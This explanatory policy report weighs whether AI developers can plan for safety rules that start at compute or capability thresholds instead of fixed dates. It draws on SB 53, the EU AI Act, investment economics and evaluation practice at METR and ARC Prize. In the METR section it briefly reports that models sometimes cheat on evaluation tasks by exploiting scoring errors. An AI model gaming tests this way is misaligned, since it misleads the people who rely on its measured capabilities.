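# Can companies plan for AI rules that start at a capability level instead of on a date?

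## What do capability triggers and fixed dates ask of a company?

AI safety laws can require companies that develop AI models to test them for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents or guard the models against theft. Some laws start these duties on a set date. Under others, the duties begin once a model reaches a certain size or shows a certain ability, or once a public authority finds that some condition holds. The difference matters to companies because they have to commit staff and money to compliance before the duties begin. Lawmakers, companies and researchers disagree about whether anyone can plan for a start that is not a date. Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

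A rule of this kind has four parts: whom it covers, when the duties begin, what the company must do, and who decides. California's SB 53, the first American law on the safety of frontier models, covers developers that "trained or initiated the training" of models that take very large amounts of computing power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's guide, *California's SB 53*. Its duties began on 1 January 2026, about three months after the governor signed it. The law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) lists the main duties. Developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The state set the start date, but developers define their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. Each framework must describe how the developer defines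 and assesses those thresholds, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

To plan for a law, a company needs to know whether the law will cover it, from when, and what it must then do. A law can make one of these clear and leave another unclear. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for its rules on "high-risk" AI systems. Companies had two years' notice, but the technical standards explaining how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. Legislators concluded in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that keeping the date risked a significant rise in costs. They moved it to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that older safety laws already cover.

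The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, warned in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* that companies unsure whether a legal definition covers them may do more than the law requires out of caution, or unintentionally do too little and face a penalty.

### Four kinds of start

A fixed date is a calendar day, written in the law, from which duties apply, such as 1 January 2026 in SB 53. Everyone can read it, and it is the same for every company. But the law must also define whom it covers, and once the date has passed, that definition alone determines when a company's duties begin. A company that trains its first very large model in 2028 will come under SB 53 on whatever day it meets the definition, so the fixed date won't help it plan.

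A compute threshold is a test based on compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its general threshold at 10^26 operations. Companies developing or planning a model above that threshold had to notify the federal government. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a processor made for this kind of work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, reaching 10^26 would take roughly ten thousand A100s running at full speed for a year.

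With a capability trigger, duties begin when a model can do a specified thing, or when testers measure that it can. The same executive order had such a trigger alongside the number. Its broader definition covered models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", such as making it much easier for non-experts to build biological or nuclear weapons. The AI Act has a relative capability trigger, which applies to models whose capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) states that the Commission does not read this as a fixed level. The bar rises as the best models improve, so whether a company's model meets it depends partly on what competitors release. The crossing is the moment when a model meets a compute or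 capability trigger.

The last kind of start depends on an official finding about either a single model or the state of the world. Under the AI Act, which uses the first sort, the Commission may designate a model as posing "systemic risk", on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The stricter duties bind from the moment it informs the company, with no notice period. A company that disagrees must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and it needs new reasons. The second sort is a conditional start, in which the rules as a whole begin when an official finds that a condition has been met, such as technical standards being ready. Lawmakers can pair a conditional start with a backstop date, when duties begin even if the condition has not been met.

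Most laws mix these kinds of trigger, and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models use nearly all of them. Duties began on 2 August 2025, and fines became possible a year later. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies whose models were already on the market have until 2 August 2027. A model falls under the stricter duties through its capabilities, which the Act presumes above a compute threshold of 10^25, or through designation. SB 53 combines a date with a compute-based definition and risk thresholds that the company sets itself. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, sorts developers into tiers by revenue and spending. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026) describes the July 2026 version, in which the largest developers are those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending of a defined kind. These developers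 carry the duties of every tier below.

### Compute beforehand, capability afterwards

The kinds of trigger differ most in when a company can know whether it has met them. Heim and Koessler explain that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of training data. Developers have good reason to do so, since the runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, and a run of 10^26 about $70 million. These figures rest on optimistic assumptions and exclude staff and earlier experiments.

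The European Commission expects a developer to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is over the AI Act's threshold, the company must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. If it is under, the company has to keep tracking the total, because later work on the model also counts. The Act presumes that a model over the threshold has certain capabilities. The company may argue in its notification that its model lacks them, but it has to prove this. Its duties still apply while it makes that argument. They start when the total crosses the threshold, which may happen partway through training, and end only if the Commission accepts the argument and tells the company so.

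Compute is also somewhat ambiguous. The AI Act counts operations spent on generating synthetic data and on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, and they note that no standard method of measurement exists. They think the details matter little, because the compute behind the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. That reasoning holds for a company far from the threshold, but less so for one near it.

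Capability is harder to plan for because evaluators can test a model during and after training, but not before. In 2024, Heim and Koessler judged forecasts of the results highly unreliable, citing wide disagreement among forecasters. Even when the model is finished, small changes in the wording of a question can alter its score, and it is difficult to prove that a model cannot do something. Work after the main training run can also improve the model, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these improvements can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. More compute generally improves performance, but Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, add the qualification "with occasional surprising leaps".

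A law can attach duties to the start of a training run only if the company can tell at that point that its model will qualify. SB 53 can use the phrase "initiated the training" because its threshold is an amount of compute, which a company can know in advance. If the threshold were a capability, the company could at best forecast whether its model would reach it, and the duties would rest on that forecast.

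Compute is much easier to know than capability, but lawmakers may still care about capability because compute is only a stand-in for it, and capability is in turn a stand-in for risk. Heim and Koessler trace three steps from compute to risk. More compute lowers a model's "loss", the measure of its errors in prediction, regularly enough that researchers speak of scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, though unevenly. On some tasks larger models have done worse, and on others ability has seemed to jump. Risk rises with capability, but it also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. None of these three relationships is tight, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

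The link between compute and capability also weakens over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. A compute threshold that captures frontier models one year can therefore miss dangerous models a few years later. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a similar problem with American export controls in the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon caught up, so the government had to revise the figure repeatedly, and eventually the measure itself became obsolete.

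Lawmakers could in principle regulate risk directly, as regulators do in other industries, instead of relying on proxies. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) give the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. They prefer such limits in theory, but find estimates of AI risk still too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk estimates to help set them.

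A trade-off remains between a measure that companies can know early and one that picks out the right models. Heim and Koessler propose using both in sequence. Compute would serve as a first filter, determining which companies must notify the government and examine their models closely. The results of that examination would then determine which safety measures a model needs. A company under such a law would learn early whether the law covers it, but it would learn which safety measures its model needs only much later, after the tests.

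### The two claims

The case against capability triggers is that companies cannot budget for a future test result. Companies hire safety staff, book outside testers and strengthen their security long before they need them. They can do that for a date, because they know it from the day the law passes. A test result does not exist until the developer has trained the model and paid for it. The result may also depend on how the testers worked, and a relative threshold shifts whenever a competitor releases something better. If the rule starts only after an official finding, the company must also plan around when officials act. It can pay for compliance it may never need, or wait and risk being in breach on the day the result arrives. Either way, its investors will want compensation for the uncertainty. A date may be crude, but it is the same for all competitors, and any firm can plan backward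 from it.

The case against fixed dates is that they aren't tied to how dangerous a model is. When the date arrives, a model that could not help anyone build a weapon comes under the same duties as one that could, and a company whose models pose little risk pays for tests and paperwork that protect nobody. If dangerous models arrive before the date, the duties come too late. Lawmakers who pick a date are also guessing how fast the technology and the standards will develop, and when they guess badly they move it, which penalizes the firms that prepared on time. Under a capability trigger, a company has little to do until one of its models gets close to the threshold. The company chooses how large a model to train, can test it during training and, if the law is well written, can read in advance what each level of capability will require. On this view, a developer can see a crossing coming because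 it follows from the developer's own decisions.

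## Why do companies say they cannot plan around a future measurement?

The case against capability triggers rests on an old idea from economics about a firm that must spend money it cannot get back before it knows whether it will need what the money buys. Compliance with an AI safety law is partly like that, since a developer whose models never meet the trigger cannot resell most of what it paid for. The work also takes months, but until its models meet the trigger, the developer could keep the money and wait to learn more.

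### What waiting is worth

The basic rule comes from Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a working paper that the future chair of the US Federal Reserve published as an article three years later. He makes two assumptions. The first is that the firm cannot undo the investment: a machine tool, once built, cannot become something very different without a large loss. The second is that news about whether the investment will pay keeps arriving, so a firm can learn more simply by waiting. In each period the firm either commits or waits. Waiting has a cost, such as lost output or the higher price of building in a hurry later. Committing carries the risk that the next period's news will show the investment to be a mistake. Put in words, the rule is to invest now only if:

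cost of delay > probability that the investment turns out to be a mistake × size of the mistake

Economists call the value of keeping an investment decision open the option value of waiting. Bernanke compares the chance to invest with a financial option, which is a right to buy something at a given price without any obligation to do so. A firm that invests uses up its option, so the investment has to earn enough to cover that loss as well as its own cost. A firm can therefore sensibly put off a project with a very large expected profit while going ahead with one whose expected profit is small. This reasoning applies even to a firm that enjoys risk. Only the possibility of bad news adds to the value of waiting, because a firm that has already invested benefits from good news anyway.

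Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) developed this approach into a general account of how firms decide, covering hiring and new products as well as equipment. The inclusion of hiring is useful here because much of an AI developer's compliance spending goes on people.

For a compliance program, the "bad news" is that the duties never arrive and the money was wasted. A company may therefore hold off even though it would be badly unprepared if its model crossed the threshold. Bernanke adds that uncertainty does not affect the decision if it is unlikely to clear up soon, a condition that advocates on both sides tend to leave out. A developer that expects to learn nothing about its next model this quarter therefore has no reason of this kind to delay this quarter. Companies are most tempted to wait when a test result is close, which is also when a late start does the most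 damage.

### One compliance program under different rules

In a hypothetical example, a compliance program costs $20 million and takes 12 months. Once the rules apply, the company must hold back its model until the program is finished, which costs $10 million a month. The company estimates a 30% chance that its model crosses the capability trigger in month 6, a 40% chance that it crosses in month 18, and a 30% chance that it never does. All figures in the table are in millions of dollars, with no discounting of later costs.

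| | Crossing in month 6 (0.3) | Crossing in month 18 (0.4) | No crossing (0.3) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger binds at once; company starts now | 20 + 6 × 10 = 80 | 20 | 20 | 24 + 8 + 6 = **38** |
| Trigger binds at once; company waits for the crossing | 20 + 12 × 10 = 140 | 20 + 12 × 10 = 140 | 0 | 42 + 56 + 0 = **98** |
| Fixed date in month 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 | **20** |
| Trigger with 12 months' notice | 20 | 20 | 0 | 6 + 8 + 0 = **14** |

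Under a trigger that binds at once, the company has to choose between starting now and waiting. By Bernanke's rule, it should start now, which leaves it better off by an expected $60 million. Waiting saves $20 million if the crossing never comes, an expected saving of 0.3 × 20 = $6 million. But it adds six months of delay if the crossing comes in month 6 and twelve if it comes in month 18, an expected cost of 0.3 × 60 + 0.4 × 120 = $66 million. Holding off until month 6 and then starting whether or not the crossing has come has a total expected cost of 0.3 × 140 + 0.7 × 20 = $56 million.

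With these numbers, uncertainty doesn't stop a company from deciding. Waiting would be cheaper only if each month of holding back cost less than about $0.9 million, or if the chance of ever crossing the threshold fell below 17.5% (with the relative odds of the two crossing dates unchanged). A company far from the frontier could well be in that position, but one that expects to be at the frontier within two years is not.

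The complaint is still partly justified, because starting now costs $24 million more than the same trigger with a year's notice. Of that, $18 million comes from the month-6 crossing, which arrives halfway through the program even if the company starts on the first day. The other $6 million is the expected waste on a program that turns out to be unnecessary. If the company knew today exactly when its model would cross, it would still face a cost of 0.3 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = $32 million. A perfect forecast is therefore worth only $6 million to the company, and most of the extra cost comes from having too little time.

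A fixed date can cause the same problem. If lawmakers set a date six months away, the company would be certain to pay $80 million ($20 million for the program and $60 million for the delay), which is more than the expected cost of the trigger. The month-18 date does well in the table because it leaves the company more time than the program takes.

The companies' complaint is most persuasive when it is about budgeting rather than expected cost. If the rule starts on a date, a finance department knows to budget $20 million. If it starts at a capability level, the expected cost is $38 million, but the company will pay either $20 million or $80 million, and its lenders have to allow for the $80 million. A notice period solves most of this problem, because the company then pays either $20 million or nothing.

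If the probability of "never" falls to zero, the fixed date and the trigger with notice both cost $20 million, because the trigger was cheaper only when the company had a 0.3 chance of not needing the program. Waiting for the crossing then costs a certain $140 million. Starting now still costs $38 million if the missing 0.3 all moves to month 18, but about $46 million if the company spreads it over both months in proportion to their existing probabilities. A developer therefore has little reason to prefer a trigger to a fixed date unless it may never cross.

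The table includes only the company's costs. If a model crosses the capability level in month 6, it stays in use for a year before any duty applies, under both the date in month 18 and the year's notice. The company avoids the $60 million cost of delay because the public is exposed to the model's risks for that year.

### What firms have done when rules were uncertain

The theory predicts that when policy is unclear, firms put off spending they cannot recover. Gulen and Ion (2016) ran the broadest test in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, comparing the capital investment of American firms with an index of policy uncertainty. The index is based mainly on how often newspaper articles use certain terms about uncertainty, and also includes measures of disagreement among economic forecasters and of doubt over tax provisions. Szudejko (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment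 (Digest Summary)*, summarizes the results, which cover 10,278 firms with quarterly data from 1987 to 2013. When the index doubled, investment rates fell by about 8.7% on average, and the effect could last for up to eight quarters. The index nearly tripled in the financial crisis, and Gulen and Ion estimate that this may explain about a third of the 32% fall in capital investment between 2007 and 2009.

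Policy uncertainty rises in bad times, when firms would cut investment anyway, so its correlation with lower investment is not enough to show that it causes the cuts. Gulen and Ion's strongest evidence is that the link was stronger for firms whose investments were harder to reverse, as the theory predicts. But their index measures policy uncertainty across the whole economy, so it cannot isolate the effect of one law, let alone the effect of starting that law at a capability level instead of on a date.

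*The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (Fabrizio, 2013) studies renewable portfolio standards, which many American states use to require electricity suppliers to get a rising share of their power from renewable sources. A wind farm built to meet such a standard loses much of its value if the state repeals it. To measure how much firms might doubt a state's commitment, Fabrizio looked at whether it had repealed an earlier electricity law. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states passed laws to restructure their electricity industries, and eight of them later repealed those laws. Her slides, *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Fabrizio, 2011), give early figures. In states that had not repealed a restructuring law, average yearly investment in new renewable capacity rose from 28 megawatts before the standard to 204 after it. In states that had, it rose from 45 to 108.

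The sample is only 49 states, and a state that repeals one energy law may differ from its neighbors in other ways, though Fabrizio checked for some of these. The result is relevant to AI law because renewable standards have yearly targets and effective dates written into them. Firms could read those dates and still invested less where the legislature had a history of reversing its policies. A date helps a company plan only as far as the company believes it, and the European Union's postponement of its high-risk rules gives companies some reason to doubt the next one. Dolls, Link and colleagues found something similar in a 2026 report on European carbon pricing. Firms that regarded climate policy as credible were far more willing to invest, and the gap was larger than the whole effect of the carbon price.

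The closest case to an AI developer's position is a group of power plants that did not know whether a rule would cover them. In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which would tighten limits on sulfur dioxide from coal plants in the eastern states starting in 2010. Florida, Minnesota and Texas, on the edge of the area, went to court to get out of it. Their plants did not learn the outcome until December 2008, when the court excused Minnesota and kept the other two in. In *Waiting on the Courts*, Dorsey (2017) compared these plants with plants in other covered states, before and after the announcement.

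A coal plant can comply with sulfur dioxide limits by installing a scrubber, which is expensive and permanent, or by buying cleaner coal or emission permits, which it can stop doing at any time. Plants in the three states installed fewer scrubbers and relied more on the reversible options. After the court's ruling, plants in Florida and Texas were relatively more likely to install scrubbers. Dorsey found that the three states' plants had responded no differently from the rest to an earlier sulfur program that faced no such lawsuit. In the published version, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), plants with a lower chance of coverage cut pollution by 13% less on average. The uncertainty also raised compliance costs by $124 million because it delayed efficient investments.

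Part of the 13%, however, came from the lawsuit making the rule less likely to apply to these plants, not from uncertainty itself. A firm spends less on a duty that it will probably escape, even if it knows the odds exactly. Dorsey himself notes that policy uncertainty in practice usually means a change in the probability that a given rule will take effect.

Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang (2022), in *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity*, come closer to separating the two. They studied a 2012 federal rule on mercury and other toxic emissions, which the Supreme Court sent back to the agency in 2015 but left in force. They used plants' decisions to install equipment or close, and a comparison with states that had firm rules of their own, to estimate how likely owners thought enforcement was. The estimate started at 100% in 2012, fell to about 43% in 2014 and was back near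 100% in 2015. They then asked what would have changed if owners had known in 2012 whether the government would enforce the rule in 2016, keeping the average probability of enforcement the same.

Early knowledge would have raised the plants' expected profits by $1.39 billion. It would also have raised the cost of pollution by between $0.65 billion and $1.78 billion, because many plants were close to shutting down and uncertainty led some of them to close. The three economists say that the result would reverse in an industry where closure was unlikely. The firms' complaint was justified, since uncertainty cost them a great deal of money, but removing it would have added pollution costs that could be less or more than the firms gained. Lawmakers who hear that a rule is hard to plan for still need to ask how the uncertainty affects the harm that the rule is meant to reduce.

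The figures in these studies can't be applied to AI developers. They measure physical capital such as wind farms and scrubbers, while compliance with an AI law consists largely of staff time, testing and security work, some of which a company would want anyway. The uncertainty in the studies also came from outside the companies, since a court might strike down a rule or a legislature might repeal it. With a capability trigger, a company can be unsure whether its own model will reach the trigger even when the rule is settled. The pattern of behavior does carry over, especially that of the coal plants that chose reversible measures until they knew whether the rule would cover them.

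### How well the complaint holds up

Economists do not all expect uncertainty to cause delay. Hassett and Metcalf (1994), in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, observed that tax rates tend to stay the same for years and then change in large jumps, while prices move all the time. In their model, uncertainty about prices slows investment and uncertainty about taxes speeds it up. A capability trigger is more like the tax case, since nothing is due until a model reaches the capability level and everything is due afterward. Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009), in *Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that companies facing uncertain rules did not necessarily postpone investment. One of the three motives they gave for going ahead was to secure resources that competitors also want. AI developers could have the same motive. If few outside laboratories can test a model for dangerous knowledge of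 biology, a developer has good reason to sign a contract with one before its rivals do.

Competition also affects which work a company delays. *Wait-and-see* (Stokey, 2016) models a firm that knows a tax change is coming but not how large it will be. The firm stops investing, saves up its projects and starts them in a burst once it learns the new rate. It can wait only because rivals cannot take the projects in the meantime. AI developers race one another over models, but no rival can take a developer's compliance program. Stokey's model therefore suggests that a developer in doubt would keep training and put off the safety work, which is the worst combination for the public. But the race also makes each month of holding a model back more expensive, and in the worked example such costs quickly made an early start worthwhile.

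Companies also often plan around uncertain measurements. A drug maker pays for years of trials without knowing whether the results will allow it to sell the drug. It copes by spending in stages and by keeping several products in development. An AI developer can do some of this by writing its testing procedures first, which is cheap, and leaving the costly security work until a model gets closer to the capability threshold. It can also use one program to comply with several laws. SB 53 requires the companies it covers to publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risk, whether or not they reach a capability trigger in another law. If half of the $20 million program also serves that purpose, the possible waste in the example drops from $20 million to $10 million and the expected waste from $6 million to $3 million. Spending in stages does not help with work that simply takes time, such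 as recruiting people with rare skills.

Complaints about uncertainty may also be a polite way of objecting to regulation. During an American dispute over taxes and regulation, Thomasson (2010), in *Myths and Realities of Regulatory Uncertainty*, dismissed most claims that uncertainty was paralyzing businesses as "little more than politically-driven spin". The worked example offers a way to tell an objection to uncertainty from an objection to regulation. The $20 million for the program is the cost of the duty itself, which the company pays under any law that ends up binding it. Any cost above that comes from how the duty starts, and a year's notice removes it. A company whose real concern is planning should accept a trigger with enough notice, since it never pays more than under the date and may pay nothing. If it rejects both the trigger and the date, it is objecting to the $20 million.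 That objection is legitimate, but lawmakers should weigh it as an argument about whether the duties are worth their cost. Industry is also divided over the start of duties, as when trade associations split over the European Union's dates in 2026.

The strongest objection to the complaint is that a developer partly controls when its own model crosses the threshold. Unlike the coal plants, which could not hurry the court, a developer decides how large a model to train, when to begin and how much further work to do on it afterwards. Suppose the company in the example can postpone the training run that would cross in month 6 until its compliance program is done in month 12. If it can use its staff and chips on something else in the meantime, each month of postponement might cost $4 million instead of $10 million. The month-6 case then costs 20 + 6 × 4 = $44 million, and the expected cost of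 starting the program now falls from $38 million to 0.3 × 44 + 0.7 × 20 = $27.2 million. If rivals are close behind and postponement costs the full $10 million a month, the company saves nothing.

A developer also cannot fully control when the rules start to apply to it under the AI Act's relative test or a designation by the Commission, since both depend on what others do. Even with a fixed threshold, the company can postpone the right training run only if it knows before the run that the model would cross it.

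## How well can a developer foresee that its model will cross a capability line?

Developers can usually forecast to within about a year when the best models will reach a given level of ability. They are worse at predicting whether their own next model will reach it, and they may still be unsure after testing that model. Some of this uncertainty is ordinary forecasting error. The rest comes from testing, because almost every choice testers make can change which side of a legal line the same model falls on.

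### How testers produce a result

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely used measure of AI progress called the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs to do the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Staff collect software tasks and pay professionals to do most of them, to learn how long each takes. They connect the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and relays its commands, and adjust the scaffold on a small practice set. The model then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated, for instance by exploiting a scoring error, and correct those scores. Finally, METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that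 chance is 50%. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

A model's measured capability can change substantially when only the test tasks change. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports new figures for models that had not changed. The estimated time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. If a law had set its threshold at three hours, GPT-5 would have crossed it months after release because METR changed its tasks. Most of the new estimates fell within the old error bars, but those were very wide.

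How well AI does research also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that AI agents, models that work through many steps on their own, completed 46% of the company's research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A model could therefore pass or fail a test of whether AI can do a developer's research, depending on how much of each kind of work the test includes.

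Tools and prompting affect a model's measured capability even when the tasks stay the same. METR ran one set of tasks on two versions of its testing software and measured a time horizon for OpenAI's o3 of 94 minutes on one and 78 on the other.

Chance matters most when a model's average score is near the line. On tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. Suppose the line is 80% on a test of 100 tasks, and a model always solves 62 of them, never solves 4, and solves each of the other 34 half the time. Its average score is 79%, but it has a 43% chance of scoring 80% or more on a single run. That chance rises to 82% if the law counts the best of three runs, and falls to about 22% if it counts the average of six.

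Scores can hide a model's weaknesses. METR has found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program checks the result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capability index.

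The last choice is the success rate used as the cutoff. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but 27 minutes at 80%. A law covering models that "can complete one-hour tasks" would therefore include this model at the 50% cutoff and exclude it at the 80% cutoff, and the drafters may not have thought to specify one.

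### A line at 80% on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds tests of machine reasoning. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and goal themselves. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who finished the same level. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%, and the highest score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). A lawmaker who set a capability line at 80% that spring could reasonably have thought that no model would reach it for years.

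The table shows ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's models since then.

| Model | Reported | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 54.9% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the September row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the November figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

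The two columns differ in what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained in July that the official setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and summarize old moves. With those two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported ARC Prize's reply that a uniform setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Since September, ARC Prize has published both results.

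If a law had set the line at 80% on ARC-AGI-3 without specifying the test setup, nobody could have determined whether GPT-6 Astra crossed it. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted one. More testing would not have helped, because whether the model passed 80% depended on the setup at every level of effort.

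Under a law that specified the adapted setup, the crossing would have come in early September. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's best published figure on a similar setup was 38.3%, though that was for a different model on a different set of games. OpenAI presumably knew more from its unreleased models. ARC Prize, which designed the test, had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even when it solved a game, but GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

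A law that took effect at 80% on the standard setup would still not have done so in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra was at 70.3%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on that setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run and not average scores, so a second attempt might well have put Fable 5.2 over the line. When ARC Prize verifies systems submitted by outside teams, it also treats scores on the public and semi-private games as agreeing if they are within 15 points of each other, which is more than the gap between 70.3% and 80%.

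For a safety law, the adapted setup is probably the better choice, since people who misuse a model will use the settings that make it work best. But each developer's adapted setup is different, so companies would no longer be taking quite the same test. A legal line also changes which result developers want. In July, OpenAI had good reason to look for settings that raised its score, but a company that would face new duties at 80% has a reason to prefer settings that lower it, and could truthfully call them the official ones.

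A law would also have to set how much can be spent on a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that, on an earlier ARC test in December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize's policy now caps spending at $10,000 per run. But ARC Prize lists costs of about $17,000 to $50,000 for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, so either it counts a run differently or it made an exception.

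ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure dangerous abilities, and ARC Prize says that its closed-ended games do not represent the complexity of the real world. A regulator who saw a model cross 80% would learn nothing about its abilities with weapons or hacking. The case is still useful because tests of dangerous abilities involve the same choices about tools, number of attempts and spending, and fewer people get to see how the testers made them.

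### From a trend to a date

Developers can forecast by extrapolating a trend rather than relying on a single score. METR has found that the time horizons of leading models double at a fairly regular pace, though the estimate depends on the starting year. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 (confidence interval 107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, from early 2026, gives almost the same pace but forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

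A developer can turn such a trend into a date:

time to crossing = doubling time × log₂(legal line ÷ current level)

METR estimates the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. Suppose the legal line is 1,280 minutes, or about 21 hours, which is two doublings away. At 131 days per doubling, the best models would cross it about nine months after the release of Opus 4.5. The wait would be about 15 months if Opus 4.5 was really at 170 minutes and doubling takes 161 days, and about three months if it was at 729 minutes and doubling takes 107 days. Both errors are unlikely to be extreme at once, so the real range is somewhat narrower. The forecast held up, as Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that public models reached up to 27 hours, though on a new and harder set of tasks.

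The error bars on capability estimates have widened as models have improved. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimated time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, going from 5 to 66 hours would take about 16 months. A legal line anywhere in that interval would have left Anthropic unsure whether its model had already crossed it.

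The main reason is a shortage of hard tasks. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, so the times for the rest are estimates. Since May 2026 METR has warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with these tasks, so for part of 2026 it could not have said firmly whether a model had crossed the 21-hour line in the example. Replacing the tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people each complete 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars.

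The full title of METR's November update says that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Because progress has been fastest on work that a computer can check, the update added tasks that depend on judgment, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* similarly found acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overestimate what AI can do on real research work. A developer can use the trend to forecast when its model will cross a line that lawmakers define by checkable tasks, but the trend is much less help with a line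 such as "can replace a researcher".

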